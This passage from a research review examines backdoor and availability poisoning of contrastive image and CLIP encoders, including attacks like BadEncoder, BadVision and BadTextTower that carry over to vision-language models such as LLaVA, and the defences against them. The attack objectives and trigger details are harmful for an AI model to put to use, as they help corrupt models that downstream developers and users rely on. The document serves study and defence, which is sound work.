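To correct for the effect, Chen and colleagues normalise BLTO's success rate by the clean encoder's. The published figures fit a simple subtraction, so the clean rates can be calculated from them. The last column of the table, also calculated, gives the share of the remaining triggered images that poisoning moved into the target class, assuming that it moved none out.

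| Dataset | Victim | Poisoned encoder | Clean encoder (implied) | Difference | Share of the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MoCo v2 | 99.1% | 86.0% | 13.1 | 94% |
| CIFAR-10 | BYOL | 99.4% | 90.3% | 9.1 | 94% |
| CIFAR-10 | SimSiam | 99.1% | 81.4% | 17.7 | 95% |
| CIFAR-10 | SimCLR | 98.7% | 83.1% | 15.6 | 92% |
| ImageNet-100 | MoCo v2 | 45.1% | 11.1% | 34.0 | 38% |
| ImageNet-100 | BYOL | 77.6% | 30.5% | 47.1 | 68% |
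| ImageNet-100 | SimSiam | 31.6% | 8.5% | 23.1 | 25% |
| ImageNet-100 | SimCLR | 51.0% | 17.2% | 33.8 | 41% |

On CIFAR-10, subtracting the clean encoder's attack success rate makes poisoning look weaker than it is. With a clean encoder, the triggers alone succeed on 86% of the images, so poisoning can add at most 14 points, and it added 13.1.

The ImageNet-100 results are easier to interpret because the clean rates are lower. Poisoning clearly contributes, but the raw success rates of 32 to 78% are well below the 96 to 99% in the original paper. Chen and colleagues used half as much poison, which may explain some of the gap.

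The challenge also weakens the batch-size experiment. If a clean encoder would already label most triggered images as trucks, the success rate could stay near 90% no matter how strongly the negatives interfered with the poison.

### Methods without negatives

BYOL and SimSiam use no negative pairs, so they test more directly whether an attacker needs them. Saha and colleagues found BYOL more vulnerable to their patch than MoCo v2, and on ImageNet-100, Noisy Alignment had its highest success rate against SimSiam. The table adds results for CTRL from two teams, both with 1% poison.

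| Tested by | Dataset | SimCLR (negatives) | BYOL (none) | SimSiam (none) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 85.3% | 61.9% | 74.9% |
| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 68.8% | 42.3% | 83.9% |
| Li and colleagues | ImageNet-100 | 20.4% | 37.9% | 39.2% |
| Sun and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 32.2% | 23.9% | 34.8% |
| Sun and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 53.5% | 85.7% | 65.0% |
| Sun and colleagues | ImageNet-100 | 46.6% | 43.2% | 35.6% |

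Attacks do not need negative pairs, since every method in the table is vulnerable. This agrees with Li and colleagues' derivation, in which matching two triggered views is enough to bring the trigger's representation closer to the object's.

Whether negatives make an attack easier or harder is less clear. In Li and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-100, SimCLR was about half as vulnerable as the other two methods. Sun and colleagues ran the same attack on the same dataset and found SimCLR the most vulnerable. On CIFAR-100, BYOL went from the least vulnerable method to the most. The victim's training recipe evidently affects these results at least as much as whether the method uses negatives.

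The methods also differ in ways besides their use of negatives, since BYOL and SimSiam rely on a predictor and blocked gradients to avoid collapse. Changing only the weight of the negatives within one method would better isolate their effect.

SigLIP is a partial comparison for CLIP-style models, because early in training its loss barely pushes a cat image with a false caption away from the text "cat". Chen and colleagues still backdoored a released SigLIP model with 99.0% success, which suggests that an attacker does not depend on that push.

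### Noise that replaces the content

A backdoor relies on many images sharing one trigger, whereas an availability attack can give every image its own noise, as one version of Contrastive Poisoning does. In this attack by He and colleagues, the attacker trains an encoder and the noise δ together to solve

minimise over θ and δ: contrastive loss of f_θ on the images x + δ(x)

The attacker chooses noise that minimises the same loss the victim minimises, because once the noise makes the views easy to match, the loss does little to make the encoder learn anything else. The attacker computes the gradients through cropping and colour changes so that the noise still works after those distortions.

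In principle, noise that is unique to each image can satisfy both halves of the loss. The two views of an image share a pattern, which gives alignment, and no other image has that pattern, which gives uniformity. He and colleagues found evidence of this shortcut mainly in alignment. In the poisoned encoder, the cosine distance between two views of a poisoned image was always close to zero, while for clean images it could be as large as one. The encoder had learned to match the noise and could not reliably match real content.

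The other version, which adds the same noise to every image in a class, causes the collision problem on a large scale. In a CIFAR-10 batch, about a tenth of the candidates share an image's noise. By the earlier calculation, the noise alone can therefore reduce SimCLR's loss by at most log 10, or 2.3, from the 6.9 that guessing gives at the paper's batch size of 512. The encoder still needs something else to tell images of the same class apart.

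The table shows linear-probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on poisoned images. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. A clean encoder reaches about 92%.

| Noise | Method used to design it | SimCLR | MoCo v2 | BYOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pattern per image | SimCLR | 44.9% | 82.0% | 85.4% |
| One pattern per image | MoCo v2 | 54.9% | 55.1% | 71.1% |
| One pattern per image | BYOL | 65.1% | 64.2% | 59.6% |
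| One pattern per class | SimCLR | 68.0% | 68.4% | 67.2% |
| One pattern per class | MoCo v2 | 60.9% | 61.9% | 59.5% |
| One pattern per class | BYOL | 60.7% | 61.8% | 56.9% |

When the attacker knows the victim's method, noise that differs between images damages SimCLR and MoCo v2, which use negatives, more than shared noise does. Shared noise does slightly more damage to BYOL, which uses no negatives. The same pattern appears on CIFAR-100, and we would expect it if negatives penalise shared noise.

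In the rows for shared noise, however, each set of noise reduces accuracy by about the same amount on all three methods, whether or not they use negatives. The per-image noise may be fitted too closely to the method used to design it, as its poor transfer from SimCLR to BYOL suggests. He et al. attribute the greater resistance of MoCo v2 and BYOL to their second, slowly updated encoder, which the noise also has to fool.

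Availability attacks need far more poisoned data than backdoor attacks. With per-image noise on 90% of the images, SimCLR's accuracy was 59.1%. Training on only the clean 10% would have given 70.6%, so adding the poisoned images lowered accuracy. With half the images poisoned, accuracy was 83.7%, compared with 85.2% for the clean half alone. At 20%, the poisoned images made no real difference.

Later work tries to make the noise effective against more kinds of training. *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* (2022) found that noise designed for supervised training transfers poorly to unsupervised training, and vice versa. *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* modifies supervised attacks by changing the data augmentation used to make the noise, so that the noise also works against contrastive training.

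CLIP is harder to attack in this way. In SimCLR, both views of an image carry its noise, so the encoder can match them by the noise alone. CLIP instead pairs each image with a caption, which the noise does not alter. *Multimodal Unlearnable Examples* (2024) points out that the noise therefore has to move the image's features toward or away from those of its caption. Methods that assign one noise pattern to each class also fail, because captioned images have no class labels.

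## How does a poisoned encoder affect downstream tasks?

A developer who builds a classifier on a poisoned encoder usually trains it on clean, correctly labelled images. This training does not remove the backdoor, because the backdoor is in the encoder, which stays frozen. The classifier is also never trained on the trigger, which Saha and colleagues ensured by keeping the poisoned photographs out of the labelled set. A linear probe only learns which region of the embedding space belongs to each class. When the encoder later maps a triggered image to the target class's region, the probe assigns it the target label.

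Training the downstream classifier on more clean labelled images doesn't remove the backdoor, because those images contain no information about the trigger. BadEncoder keeps the embeddings of clean images close to those from the original encoder, so the developer trains nearly the same probe as on a clean encoder, and extra clean images only sharpen its decision boundaries. Even adding triggered images with correct labels might not help much. BadEncoder gives all triggered images almost the same embedding, and no classifier can separate a triggered cat from a triggered truck if their embeddings coincide.

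### An example in two dimensions

Suppose each embedding is a point (x, y) on a circle of radius one, described by its angle. Photographs of cats cluster around 10° and photographs of trucks around 80°. A probe trained on equal numbers of both puts its boundary halfway between them, at 45°, and classifies an image as a truck when y − x is positive.

The zero-shot classifier uses captions instead. CLIP embeds captions apart from images, so let "cat" be at −40° and "truck" at 100°. The boundary is halfway between them, at 30°. Both classifiers label the clean photographs correctly.

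The attacker's target class is "truck". The table shows what happens to a cat photograph with the trigger.

| Encoder | Angle | y − x | Probe's label | Cosine with "cat" | Cosine with "truck" | Zero-shot label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15° | −0.71 | Cat | 0.57 | 0.09 | Cat |
| Poisoned | 75° | 0.71 | Truck | −0.42 | 0.91 | Truck |

The two classifiers are the same in both rows, and only the photograph's embedding has moved.

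Saha and colleagues found a similar pattern when they projected real MoCo v2 embeddings onto two dimensions. The clean encoder scattered triggered images among all the classes, but the poisoned one grouped them around the target class. Such projections distort distances, so the false-positive counts reported earlier are stronger evidence.

### What the attacker has to guess correctly

The attacker can choose the label that triggered images receive only if the downstream task includes the target class or something close to it. Otherwise, triggered images still go to one part of the embedding space, and the attack causes errors because the classifier gives them whichever label it has assigned there.

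BadEncoder also needs a reference image that the victim's classifier labels correctly. Jia and colleagues tested this with three truck photographs from the internet, using an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 and a classifier trained on STL10.

| Reference image | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| First truck | 99.73% | 76.18% |
| Second truck | 11.64% | 76.10% |
| Third truck | 0.23% | 75.63% |
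| All three | 99.24% | 75.33% |

The classifier mislabelled the second and third trucks, and triggered images appear to have been given the same wrong labels. The third result is far below the 10.38% that a clean encoder gives. A tenth of the test images are real trucks, so the trigger must have made the classifier mislabel most of those too.

Jia and colleagues conclude that one correctly classified reference image is enough for the attack to succeed, but the geometry does not guarantee this. With several references, the loss pulls triggered images toward the average direction of all the references, and two misclassified ones could move that average out of the target class. The attack worked with these three truck photographs, but one set of references can't establish a general rule.

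The trigger size needed also varies by task. For encoders trained on CIFAR-10, the attack worked well with triggers of at least 3 × 3 pixels on house numbers, 5 × 5 on STL10 and 10 × 10 on traffic signs. With an encoder trained on STL10, 3 × 3 was enough for traffic signs. An attacker who doesn't know the task would therefore do better with a larger trigger.

A single classifier can inherit several backdoors. Jia and colleagues assigned separate triggers to aeroplanes, horses and trucks, and all three attacks succeeded more than 99.7% of the time on STL10.

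### When a Rottweiler trigger produces Dobermans

The developer chooses the downstream classes, so a trigger can move an image's embedding close to the target class but still leave the image in a different class. In Saha and colleagues' test on the full ImageNet, the Rottweiler trigger also produced other dog breeds. Only 2% of the triggered images from other classes were labelled "Rottweiler", compared with an average of 34% on ImageNet-100 when every image of the target class carried the patch. The poisoned share of the full dataset was one-tenth of that in ImageNet-100, which probably explains part of the difference, but the full dataset also has many more dog breeds that the classifier could assign to the triggered images.

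An attacker can also target a group of related classes instead of a single class. Saha and colleagues put the same trigger on a tenth of the images in each of ten cat classes, from Persian cats to jaguars. Five of the ten classes with the most false positives were then cats. The highest counts among these were 1,538 for Egyptian cats, 608 for tabby cats and 561 for tiger cats.

When a backdoor targets one dog breed, triggered images that are classified as other breeds count as failures, but they would count as successes in a task with a single class for dogs. A trigger aimed at a broad category may therefore work on more downstream tasks than one aimed at a narrow class, which helps an attacker who must guess the task in advance.

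### Why a backdoor can work zero-shot but fail with a probe

Carlini and Terzis found that in targeted poisoning, the linear probe was vulnerable exactly when the zero-shot classifier was, but with backdoors, the zero-shot classifier could be vulnerable when the probe was not. They could not explain this difference.

One possible cause is that the two classifiers have different decision boundaries. If the trigger in the example moves the cat photograph only to 35°, its cosine is 0.42 with "truck" and 0.26 with "cat", so the zero-shot label is "truck". But y − x is −0.25, so the probe still predicts "cat". False captions train the model to match triggered images with text, but no term in the CLIP loss directly pulls those images toward photographs of the target class. The banana backdoor of Bansal and colleagues fits this explanation because its triggered images matched the description of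 a banana but stayed far from photographs of bananas.

The probe may also give little weight to the direction in which the trigger moves an image. Suppose the trigger adds a vector d to the embedding, at right angles to every clean embedding in the probe's training set. A linear classifier trained by gradient descent from zero builds the weights of each class from those embeddings:

w = Σᵢ aᵢ f(xᵢ), so w·d = 0

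Here f is the encoder and the aᵢ are numbers set by training. The trigger then can't change the probe's answer. Zero-shot classification uses the caption's embedding g(c) in place of w, and g(c)·d can be large. The 50,000 images Carlini and Terzis used for their probe must vary at least slightly in most directions, so the effect would be partial. This effect would also explain why targeted poisoning shows no such gap, because an ordinary photograph has no trigger to push its embedding in an unusual direction. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation.

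A third possibility is that the model has hardly learned what the object named by the target word looks like, which fits Zhang and colleagues' results for rare classes such as Rottweilers. An image with the trigger could then have an embedding close to the word's embedding but not to those of any pictures of the object.

The gap does not always appear. BadEncoder succeeded more than 99% of the time on CLIP with both kinds of classifier, which makes sense because it moves triggered images toward a photograph that both can recognise. More surprisingly, a 2026 reproduction of Carlini and Terzis's attack reached 100% on both. The gap may have closed because the reproduction started from OpenAI's trained weights instead of training from scratch, or because it tested only ten classes instead of 1,000.

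Many papers would not show such a gap. For example, *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) tests poisoned encoders both zero-shot and with a linear probe but reports a single success rate for each attack.

### One poisoned model, several uses

The reproduction comes from Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Native Success*, who examined what happens when developers put the same poisoned CLIP model to different uses. They sort the uses by which of the model's outputs they read:

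- **Image embeddings alone**, as in a classifier trained on frozen image features.
- **Text embeddings alone**, as when a system stores the embeddings of prompts or search queries.
- **The similarity score between image and text**, as in zero-shot classification, image search, reordering a short list of results, or picking the best of several generated images.

A trigger also works only if the system accepts the type of input that contains it. A patch on a photograph can't be included in a typed query, so Xiang and colleagues mark such combinations as not applicable instead of counting them as failed attacks.

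Xiang and colleagues planted five published attacks in a vision-transformer version of CLIP, froze each poisoned model and changed only how it was used. Most tests used CIFAR-10, where chance accuracy is 10%. The attacks included some covered earlier and one by Bai and colleagues that is also called BadCLIP but works through learned prompts. The last row shows Xiang and colleagues' own attack, BadTextTower. The reranking column shows the percentage-point change in how often a target item ranked first when the query contained the trigger.

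| Attack | Zero-shot classification | Classifier on image features | Image–text retrieval | Reranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 99.98% | 99.96% | 0.01% | – |
| BadCLIP (Liang and colleagues) | 99.94% | 99.92% | 0.01% | – |
| False captions (Carlini and Terzis) | 100% | 100% | 0.01% | – |
| BadCLIP (Bai and colleagues) | 9.73% | 100% | 0.10% | – |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 9.71% | – | 0.09% | −2.5 |
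| BadTextTower | – | – | – | +96.5 |

Xiang and colleagues paired a poisoned encoder with a clean one to find out which encoder carried each backdoor. For the first three attacks, the success rate stayed at or above 99.9% with a poisoned image encoder and a clean text encoder, but fell to chance with the reverse pairing. Carlini and Terzis had worried that training might move the caption embeddings instead of the image embeddings, but that did not happen in this set-up.

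The prompt attack, by contrast, succeeds every time when its learned prompt and trigger are used together, but only about 10% of the time with either one alone. The 100% in the table therefore doesn't mean that a classifier built on the image features would inherit the backdoor.

ToxicTextCLIP looks harmless in these tests, but the evidence for that is weak. The reproduced attack put a target among the first five results for only 7.5% of triggered queries, whereas Yao and colleagues had reported a target in first place for 50 to 99%. Xiang and colleagues tried eight settings and raised the figure to 21.5%, but without any benefit in reranking. In the reranking test shown in the table, a target already came first 98.5% of the time without the trigger, so even a perfect attack could have added only 1.5 points. In the same test of BadTextTower, a target came first 3.5% of the time without the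 trigger.

BadTextTower requires control of training and alters only the text encoder. It makes a query about cars behave like one about aeroplanes when the query contains the meaningless word "xbtd". Every triggered search of the CIFAR-10 images returned an aeroplane first. The attack's success rate was only 0.17% with a classifier that uses only image features, so an auditor who ran that test alone would have missed the backdoor.

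A poisoned encoder's success rate and accuracy therefore apply only to the use in which they were measured. All the models with image backdoors kept about 97 to 98% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, but some had changed in other ways. When Xiang and colleagues had models choose among six generated images, clean CLIP picked the target image 24.8% of the time, while the model poisoned with false captions picked it 11.2% of the time, although no image trigger was present. Fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, rather than the poison, may have caused this difference, since the comparison did not include a model fine-tuned on clean data.

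### Poisoned search results

The near-zero retrieval figures for image backdoors are hard to interpret because Xiang and colleagues describe the test only loosely, as allowing a trigger in the image or the text. Their further tests on COCO photographs used only a text trigger. Attacks that use image patches scored exactly zero there, which is unsurprising because those models had not been trained to respond to the trigger word.

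The more relevant case for an image backdoor is a collection that contains triggered photographs. Success in zero-shot classification doesn't show that the backdoor would also work in search, because classification finds the caption closest to a given image, while search finds the images closest to a given query. A triggered photograph of a cat may be closer to "truck" than to any other caption and still rank below hundreds of real trucks. The text-to-image half of the CLIP loss trains the comparison used in search, so false captions could plausibly affect search as well, but these experiments don't measure that.

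Attacks on the text side have clearer effects. Yang, He and colleagues showed that false pairs can make searches for sheep return aeroplanes, with no trigger in the query. BadTextTower adds a trigger and also works on natural photographs. In a collection of 5,000 COCO images, including 250 of aeroplanes, the trigger raised the share of car queries that returned an aeroplane first by 52.5 percentage points. It also raised the number of queries with an aeroplane in the top five results from none to all 200. In one case, the highest-ranked aeroplane rose from position 886 to first.

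A poisoned encoder can also compromise a system whose other parts are clean. Xiang and colleagues used a clean image generator to produce groups of six images and CLIP to choose one from each group. With BadTextTower and a triggered query, CLIP chose the aeroplane image in all 500 groups.

### Vision-language models with a frozen encoder

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures by passing an encoder's output to a large language model. *LeVLJEPA*, a 2026 paper on training such encoders without negatives, describes this as one of their main current uses. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) explains that in the open model LLaVA-1.5, a CLIP encoder turns each picture into 576 vectors, which a small two-layer network called the projector converts into the language model's input format.

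The projector works much like a linear probe. It learns from clean images how to map embeddings to inputs for the language model. If a triggered image has the embedding of something else, the projector maps that embedding in the same way, and the language model describes the wrong content.

*Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) introduces BadVision, an attack built on this principle. The attacker alters a published encoder, without knowing which language model or task will use it, to make every triggered picture look to the language model like one target image. Liu and Zhang point out that models such as LLaVA and MiniGPT keep their encoders frozen, so the backdoor passes to them intact.

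Fooling a language model that uses the encoder is harder than fooling a classifier, which gives the same label anywhere in the target class's region. A language model can also describe colours, background and setting, so the attacker has to reproduce the target image's features in detail. The language model takes the encoder's internal features as input, and these can contain more than 40,000 numbers, compared with about 512 in a typical classification embedding.

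BadVision first freezes the clean encoder and searches for faint noise that moves any picture's features toward those of the target image. It then fixes this noise as the trigger and fine-tunes the encoder to minimise

−average over x of s( f′(x ⊕ t), f(r) )

where f is the clean encoder, f′ the altered one, r the target image, t the trigger and s cosine similarity. Compared with BadEncoder's first term, this loss takes the target's features from the clean encoder, so they can't drift during the attack. Other terms preserve normal behaviour and make the encoder ignore noise that isn't the trigger.

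Liu and Zhang report a success rate above 99% with two types of encoder, and a 77.6% relative error in visual understanding across eight benchmarks. The trigger search alone might account for part of this, as with the optimised triggers discussed earlier. However, Liu and Zhang found that faint universal noise was much less effective when the encoder had no backdoor.

The resulting errors are also more flexible than those of many earlier attacks on vision-language models, which made the model insert a fixed sentence. A model with a BadVision encoder answers follow-up questions consistently, as if it had been shown the target image. An encoder backdoor can pass to any model that uses the encoder, whereas backdoors planted by training the whole system don't transfer even between the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA, because they depend on the language model's weights.

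It is less certain that a data-poisoning attacker can get this far. Liu and Zhang poisoned two CLIP encoders with false captions and measured how similar 4,000 triggered images were to a chosen target image. On COCO photographs, the average cosine similarity rose only from 0.120 to 0.126 in one encoder and from 0.232 to 0.265 in the other. BadCLIP (the version by Liang and colleagues) reached similar values, 0.127 and 0.244. Liu and Zhang suggest this is because CLIP aligns images and captions in a shared space of only about 512 dimensions, which loses details of the target image, and because poisoning can link the trigger to a label without fixing the exact features of triggered images. However, they tested similarity to one particular image, so a poisoned encoder might still make a language model mention bananas, for example, even if it can't make the model describe the attacker's photograph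 of them.

Attackers can also target parts of these systems other than the encoder. *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) targets the small network between the encoder and the language model, which developers may also download from third parties. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) hides the backdoor in a component of the model's architecture and reports effects on CLIP, LLaVA and the newer Qwen3-VL. Neither attack depends on a contrastive loss, so a cleanly trained encoder would not prevent them.

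### Fine-tuning the whole network

Some developers retrain the encoder along with the classifier. This can weaken a backdoor, but only as a side effect, because the new training data contain no trigger. For one small step with learning rate η, the embedding of a triggered image changes by approximately

−η Σᵢ J(x ⊕ t) J(xᵢ)ᵀ gᵢ

The sum runs over the clean training images xᵢ. J is the matrix of derivatives of an image's embedding with respect to the encoder's weights, and gᵢ is the gradient of the task's loss with respect to the embedding of xᵢ. If triggered and clean images depend on different weights, the product of the two matrices is zero and the triggered embedding does not move. If they share weights, it moves, but the loss does not direct it back to the correct class. Training also shifts the classifier's boundaries, which can change the label even when the embedding barely moves.

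In the experiments described earlier, full fine-tuning lowered the success rate of the colour-ripple attack CTRL by about 15 percentage points and halved that of DRUPE, while ordinary fine-tuning on clean captioned images had almost no effect on BadCLIP++. The experiments used different attacks, encoders and training schedules, so they don't show how much fine-tuning a given backdoor will survive.

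## Which defences work, and at what cost?

Several defences stop ordinary patch backdoors while lowering clean accuracy by a few percentage points at most. Their requirements are often a bigger drawback, since the defender may need a second training run, tens of thousands of clean images or access to the encoder's weights. Some defences that nearly eliminated backdoors in their own papers did much worse when other teams tested them.

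A developer who trains the encoder can filter the data or change the training. Someone who downloads a finished encoder can only test it for a backdoor or try to repair it.

### Why defences for labelled training fail

Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), a defence for supervised training, relies on a network's tendency to learn a trigger faster than it learns real objects. It sets aside the examples with the lowest loss early in training and then makes the network unlearn them. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* tests ABL on CIFAR-10, with CTRL's colour ripple added to 1% of the images.

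| Share of data set aside | Poison found, supervised training | Poison found, SimCLR |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92.8% | 2.4% |
| 5% | 99.4% | 39.6% |
| 10% | 99.8% | 56.0% |
| 20% | 99.8% | 63.6% |

On SimCLR, ABL did little better than chance when it set aside 1% of the images, since a random 1% would contain about 1% of the poison. Even when it set aside a fifth of the data, it missed more than a third of the poison. ABL failed because entanglement makes SimCLR's loss fall at a similar pace on poisoned and clean images.

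Defences that look for separate features had the same problem:

- **Activation clustering** searches each class for a small group of images with unusual features. It rated the target class as less suspicious than some clean classes.
- **SCAn** tests whether a class looks like a mixture of two populations. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it found 66.5% of the supervised poison but 28.0% of the SimCLR poison.
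- **Fine-pruning** removes neurons that clean images rarely activate. Removing about 240 neurons eliminated the supervised backdoor, but in contrastive encoders the attack's success rate and clean accuracy fell together.

These failures depend on the trigger as well as on contrastive training. With a patch instead of the ripple, SCAn found 63.3% of the SimCLR poison, close to the 71.8% it found under supervised training. Another defence, Neural Cleanse, reconstructs the smallest trigger for each class and flags a class if its anomaly score exceeds 2. The patch scored 4.57 under supervised training and 1.09 under SimCLR, but the ripple scored below 2 under both, so Neural Cleanse would have missed it.

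### Filtering dense clusters

The same researchers noticed that a SimCLR encoder places poisoned images much closer together than clean images of any class, so they built a filter that trains an encoder on the suspect data, removes the densest clusters and trains again on the rest. The filter finds these clusters with DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points with many close neighbours.

Before filtering, the attack succeeded 98.3% of the time and clean accuracy was 82.1%. The table shows the results after retraining. The number of poisoned images left is calculated from the detection rates.

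| Poisoning rate | Minimum cluster size | Poison removed | Clean images removed | Poisoned images left | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 96.6% | 10.2% | 17 | 13.3% | 80.1% |
| 1% | 100 | 80.1% | 0.4% | 100 | 43.8% | 81.8% |
| 5% | 30 | 98.8% | 9.8% | 30 | 19.9% | 77.8% |
| 5% | 100 | 97.8% | 0.4% | 55 | 59.8% | 78.1% |

The filter has to remove nearly all the poison. In the last row, it removed almost 98%, but the remaining 55 images were enough for the attack to succeed more than half the time. Another clustering method, OPTICS, found 99.6% of the poison at the 1% rate without removing any clean images, but it took 1.5 hours, compared with about 10 seconds for DBSCAN, even though CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images.

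The researchers also tested a method that prunes the trained encoder. It uses the weights to estimate how strongly each channel can amplify a small change in the input, then removes the channels with estimates far above the average. This reduced the attack's success rate to 14.3%, with 80.4% accuracy on clean images. The method worked only when the cut-off was between 2.2 and 3.0 standard deviations above the average, compared with 1.8 to 6.5 for a supervised backdoor. The pruning needs no data, but the researchers chose the cut-off by tracking accuracy, which requires labelled images.

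Pruning can also compensate for a poorly tuned filter. Pruning the encoder in the second row reduced the attack's success rate from 43.8% to 12.6%, with a clean accuracy of 79.6%.

### Filtering isolated images in CLIP

Huang and colleagues found the opposite pattern in CLIP, where poisoned images have unusually few close neighbours. Their simplest detector scores an image by its distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in a random batch, written d_k. A second detector, the simplified local outlier factor (SLOF), compares that distance with the same measure for each of the neighbours o:

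SLOF(q) = (1/k) Σₒ d_k(q) / d_k(o)

The sum runs over the k nearest neighbours of image q. The score is 1 if q and its neighbours all have a d_k of 0.8, and rises to 1.5 if only q's d_k increases to 1.2, meaning q is more isolated than its neighbours. A third detector, DAO, raises each ratio to a power that reflects how quickly the number of points grows with distance from the neighbour in that ratio.

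Huang and colleagues used k = 16 and batches of 2,048. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, each batch contains 0.2 poisoned images on average, so a poisoned image usually has only clean neighbours.

Detection was measured by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives 50%. The table covers attacks on models trained on Conceptual Captions.

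| Attack | SLOF, ResNet-50 | ABL, ResNet-50 | SLOF, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, false captions | 99.86% | 27.86% | 96.42% |
| Patch, true captions | 97.10% | 63.50% | 71.48% |
| Blended image | 99.88% | 60.07% | 88.43% |
| Three triggers, several targets | 98.74% | 53.24% | 86.16% |
| One chosen photograph | 99.96% | 55.37% | 98.51% |

Detection was weaker with the vision transformer. With that encoder, the distance measure alone scored 99.68% on the blended image, better than SLOF, but it was no better on true captions. Huang and colleagues suggest that a defender clean the data with a ResNet-50 and then train any other encoder on what remains.

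A high AUC can still mean many false alarms when poison is rare. With a ResNet-50, SLOF flagged 0.25% of clean images when set to catch 95% of the poison for the false-caption patch, but 11.2% for the true-caption patch. In their main defence, Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, this discards about 1,000 clean pairs for every poisoned one.

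Retraining on the remaining 90% of the pairs reduced the patch attack's success rate from 100% to 0% and lowered zero-shot accuracy only from 17.0% to 16.2%. Many of the discarded pairs probably had little training value. For example, some of the highest-scoring images were placeholders for pictures that were no longer available, paired with the original captions.

The filter also found what may be an accidental backdoor in Conceptual Captions, where 798 similar images of a birthday cake had the same caption. Huang and colleagues reconstructed a trigger from their own CLIP model, and adding it to other pictures made the model choose that caption 92.4% of the time. A trigger reconstructed from a publicly released model worked 98.9% of the time. A similar search for great white sharks, a class with no suspected backdoor, produced triggers that worked 45.4% and 13.1% of the time. This makes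 a real backdoor more likely, although the shark search started from random pixels and the cake search from a picture of a cake.

Scoring the dataset took about 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs. That does not include the time needed to train the CLIP model that supplies the embeddings (about 100 GPU-hours) or to train another model on the filtered data.

### Why poison can look both dense and isolated

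Both findings can be true of the same poisoned images. Suppose 300 triggered images lie close together, far from everything else. A filter that examines the whole dataset of 3 million images finds a dense cluster, but if a filter draws only 2,048 images, its sample usually includes at most one triggered image, far from the clean ones.

Poisoning rate does not fully explain the difference. In CLIP, the distance measure had an AUC of at least 99.75% at every rate Huang and colleagues tested up to 5%, and 95.4% at 10%. At 5%, an average batch contains about 100 poisoned images, far more than the 16 neighbours the measure uses. If those images formed one tight group, they should no longer look isolated. The dense SimCLR clusters appeared at 1% and 5%, so the findings conflict even at the same rates.

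Captions probably explain part of it. In the closest CLIP equivalent to a SimCLR attack, the trigger appears only on images whose true captions name the target. These images were harder to detect, as expected if they overlapped with the target class. False captions can leave triggered images separate from that class. In *InverTune* (2026), Sun, Li and colleagues examined a CLIP model that BadCLIP had poisoned with false captions about mushrooms. Triggered images matched the word "mushroom" but remained separate from photographs of mushrooms in the model's embedding space. However, Huang and colleagues' attacks with true and false captions also used different poisoning rates, so their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the captions.

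The measures also differ. The entanglement ratio uses equal numbers of poisoned images and clean images from each class, so it doesn't reflect how rare poison is in the training set. Huang and colleagues keep the real proportions and count text embeddings as possible neighbours. Neither team applied the other's measure to its own encoders, so the effect of this difference is untested.

### RoCLIP breaks up false pairs

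The filters above require a first training run on the suspect data. A developer could instead discard pairs with low image–text similarity early in that run. But *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) reports that, at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a cut-off that removed 75% of the poisoned pairs after one epoch would also have removed 44.3% of the clean pairs. The paper proposes changing the pairs rather than discarding them.

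RoCLIP keeps a changing pool of captions. In some epochs, it pairs each image with the most similar caption in the pool instead of its own. A photograph of a deer falsely captioned "truck" will probably get a caption that isn't about trucks, while a correctly captioned one can still get a suitable caption. RoCLIP uses the original pairs in the remaining epochs because the matches are unreliable early in training. It also randomly alters images and captions.

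RoCLIP reduced the success rate of a patch backdoor from 78% to 0% when it used pool matching every third epoch. It also reduced successful attacks on chosen photographs from 15 in 16 to 2 in 16. Matching every second epoch kept successful attacks on chosen photographs at 2 in 16 even when 1% of the data was poisoned, but zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 34.9% to 21.3%.

The random alterations may provide much of the protection. In a smaller test on 100,000 pairs, they alone reduced backdoor success from 42.3% to 0.33% and raised linear-probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62.1% to 72.9%. Adding the pool cut the success rate of attacks on chosen photographs from 12.5% to zero, but lowered accuracy to 67.1%.

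### SafeCLIP delays suspicious pairs

SafeCLIP, a later method from the same team, tries to keep false pairs out of the CLIP loss until it can recognise them:

1. For five epochs, it trains the image and text encoders separately. Images move toward similar images and captions toward similar captions, so a falsely captioned cat moves closer to other cats.
2. For one epoch, it applies the CLIP loss at a hundredth of the usual learning rate. This connects the broad groups of images and captions while leaving most false pairs far apart.
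3. It puts the pairs with the highest image–text similarity in a safe set and the rest in a risky set. The CLIP loss then applies only to the safe set, while training on the risky set continues separately for images and text. The safe set grows by 1% of the data each epoch.

The slow training has to be brief. In one test, 0.09% of the poisoned pairs ended up in the safe set after one slow epoch, compared with 12.28% after none and 6.8% after two.

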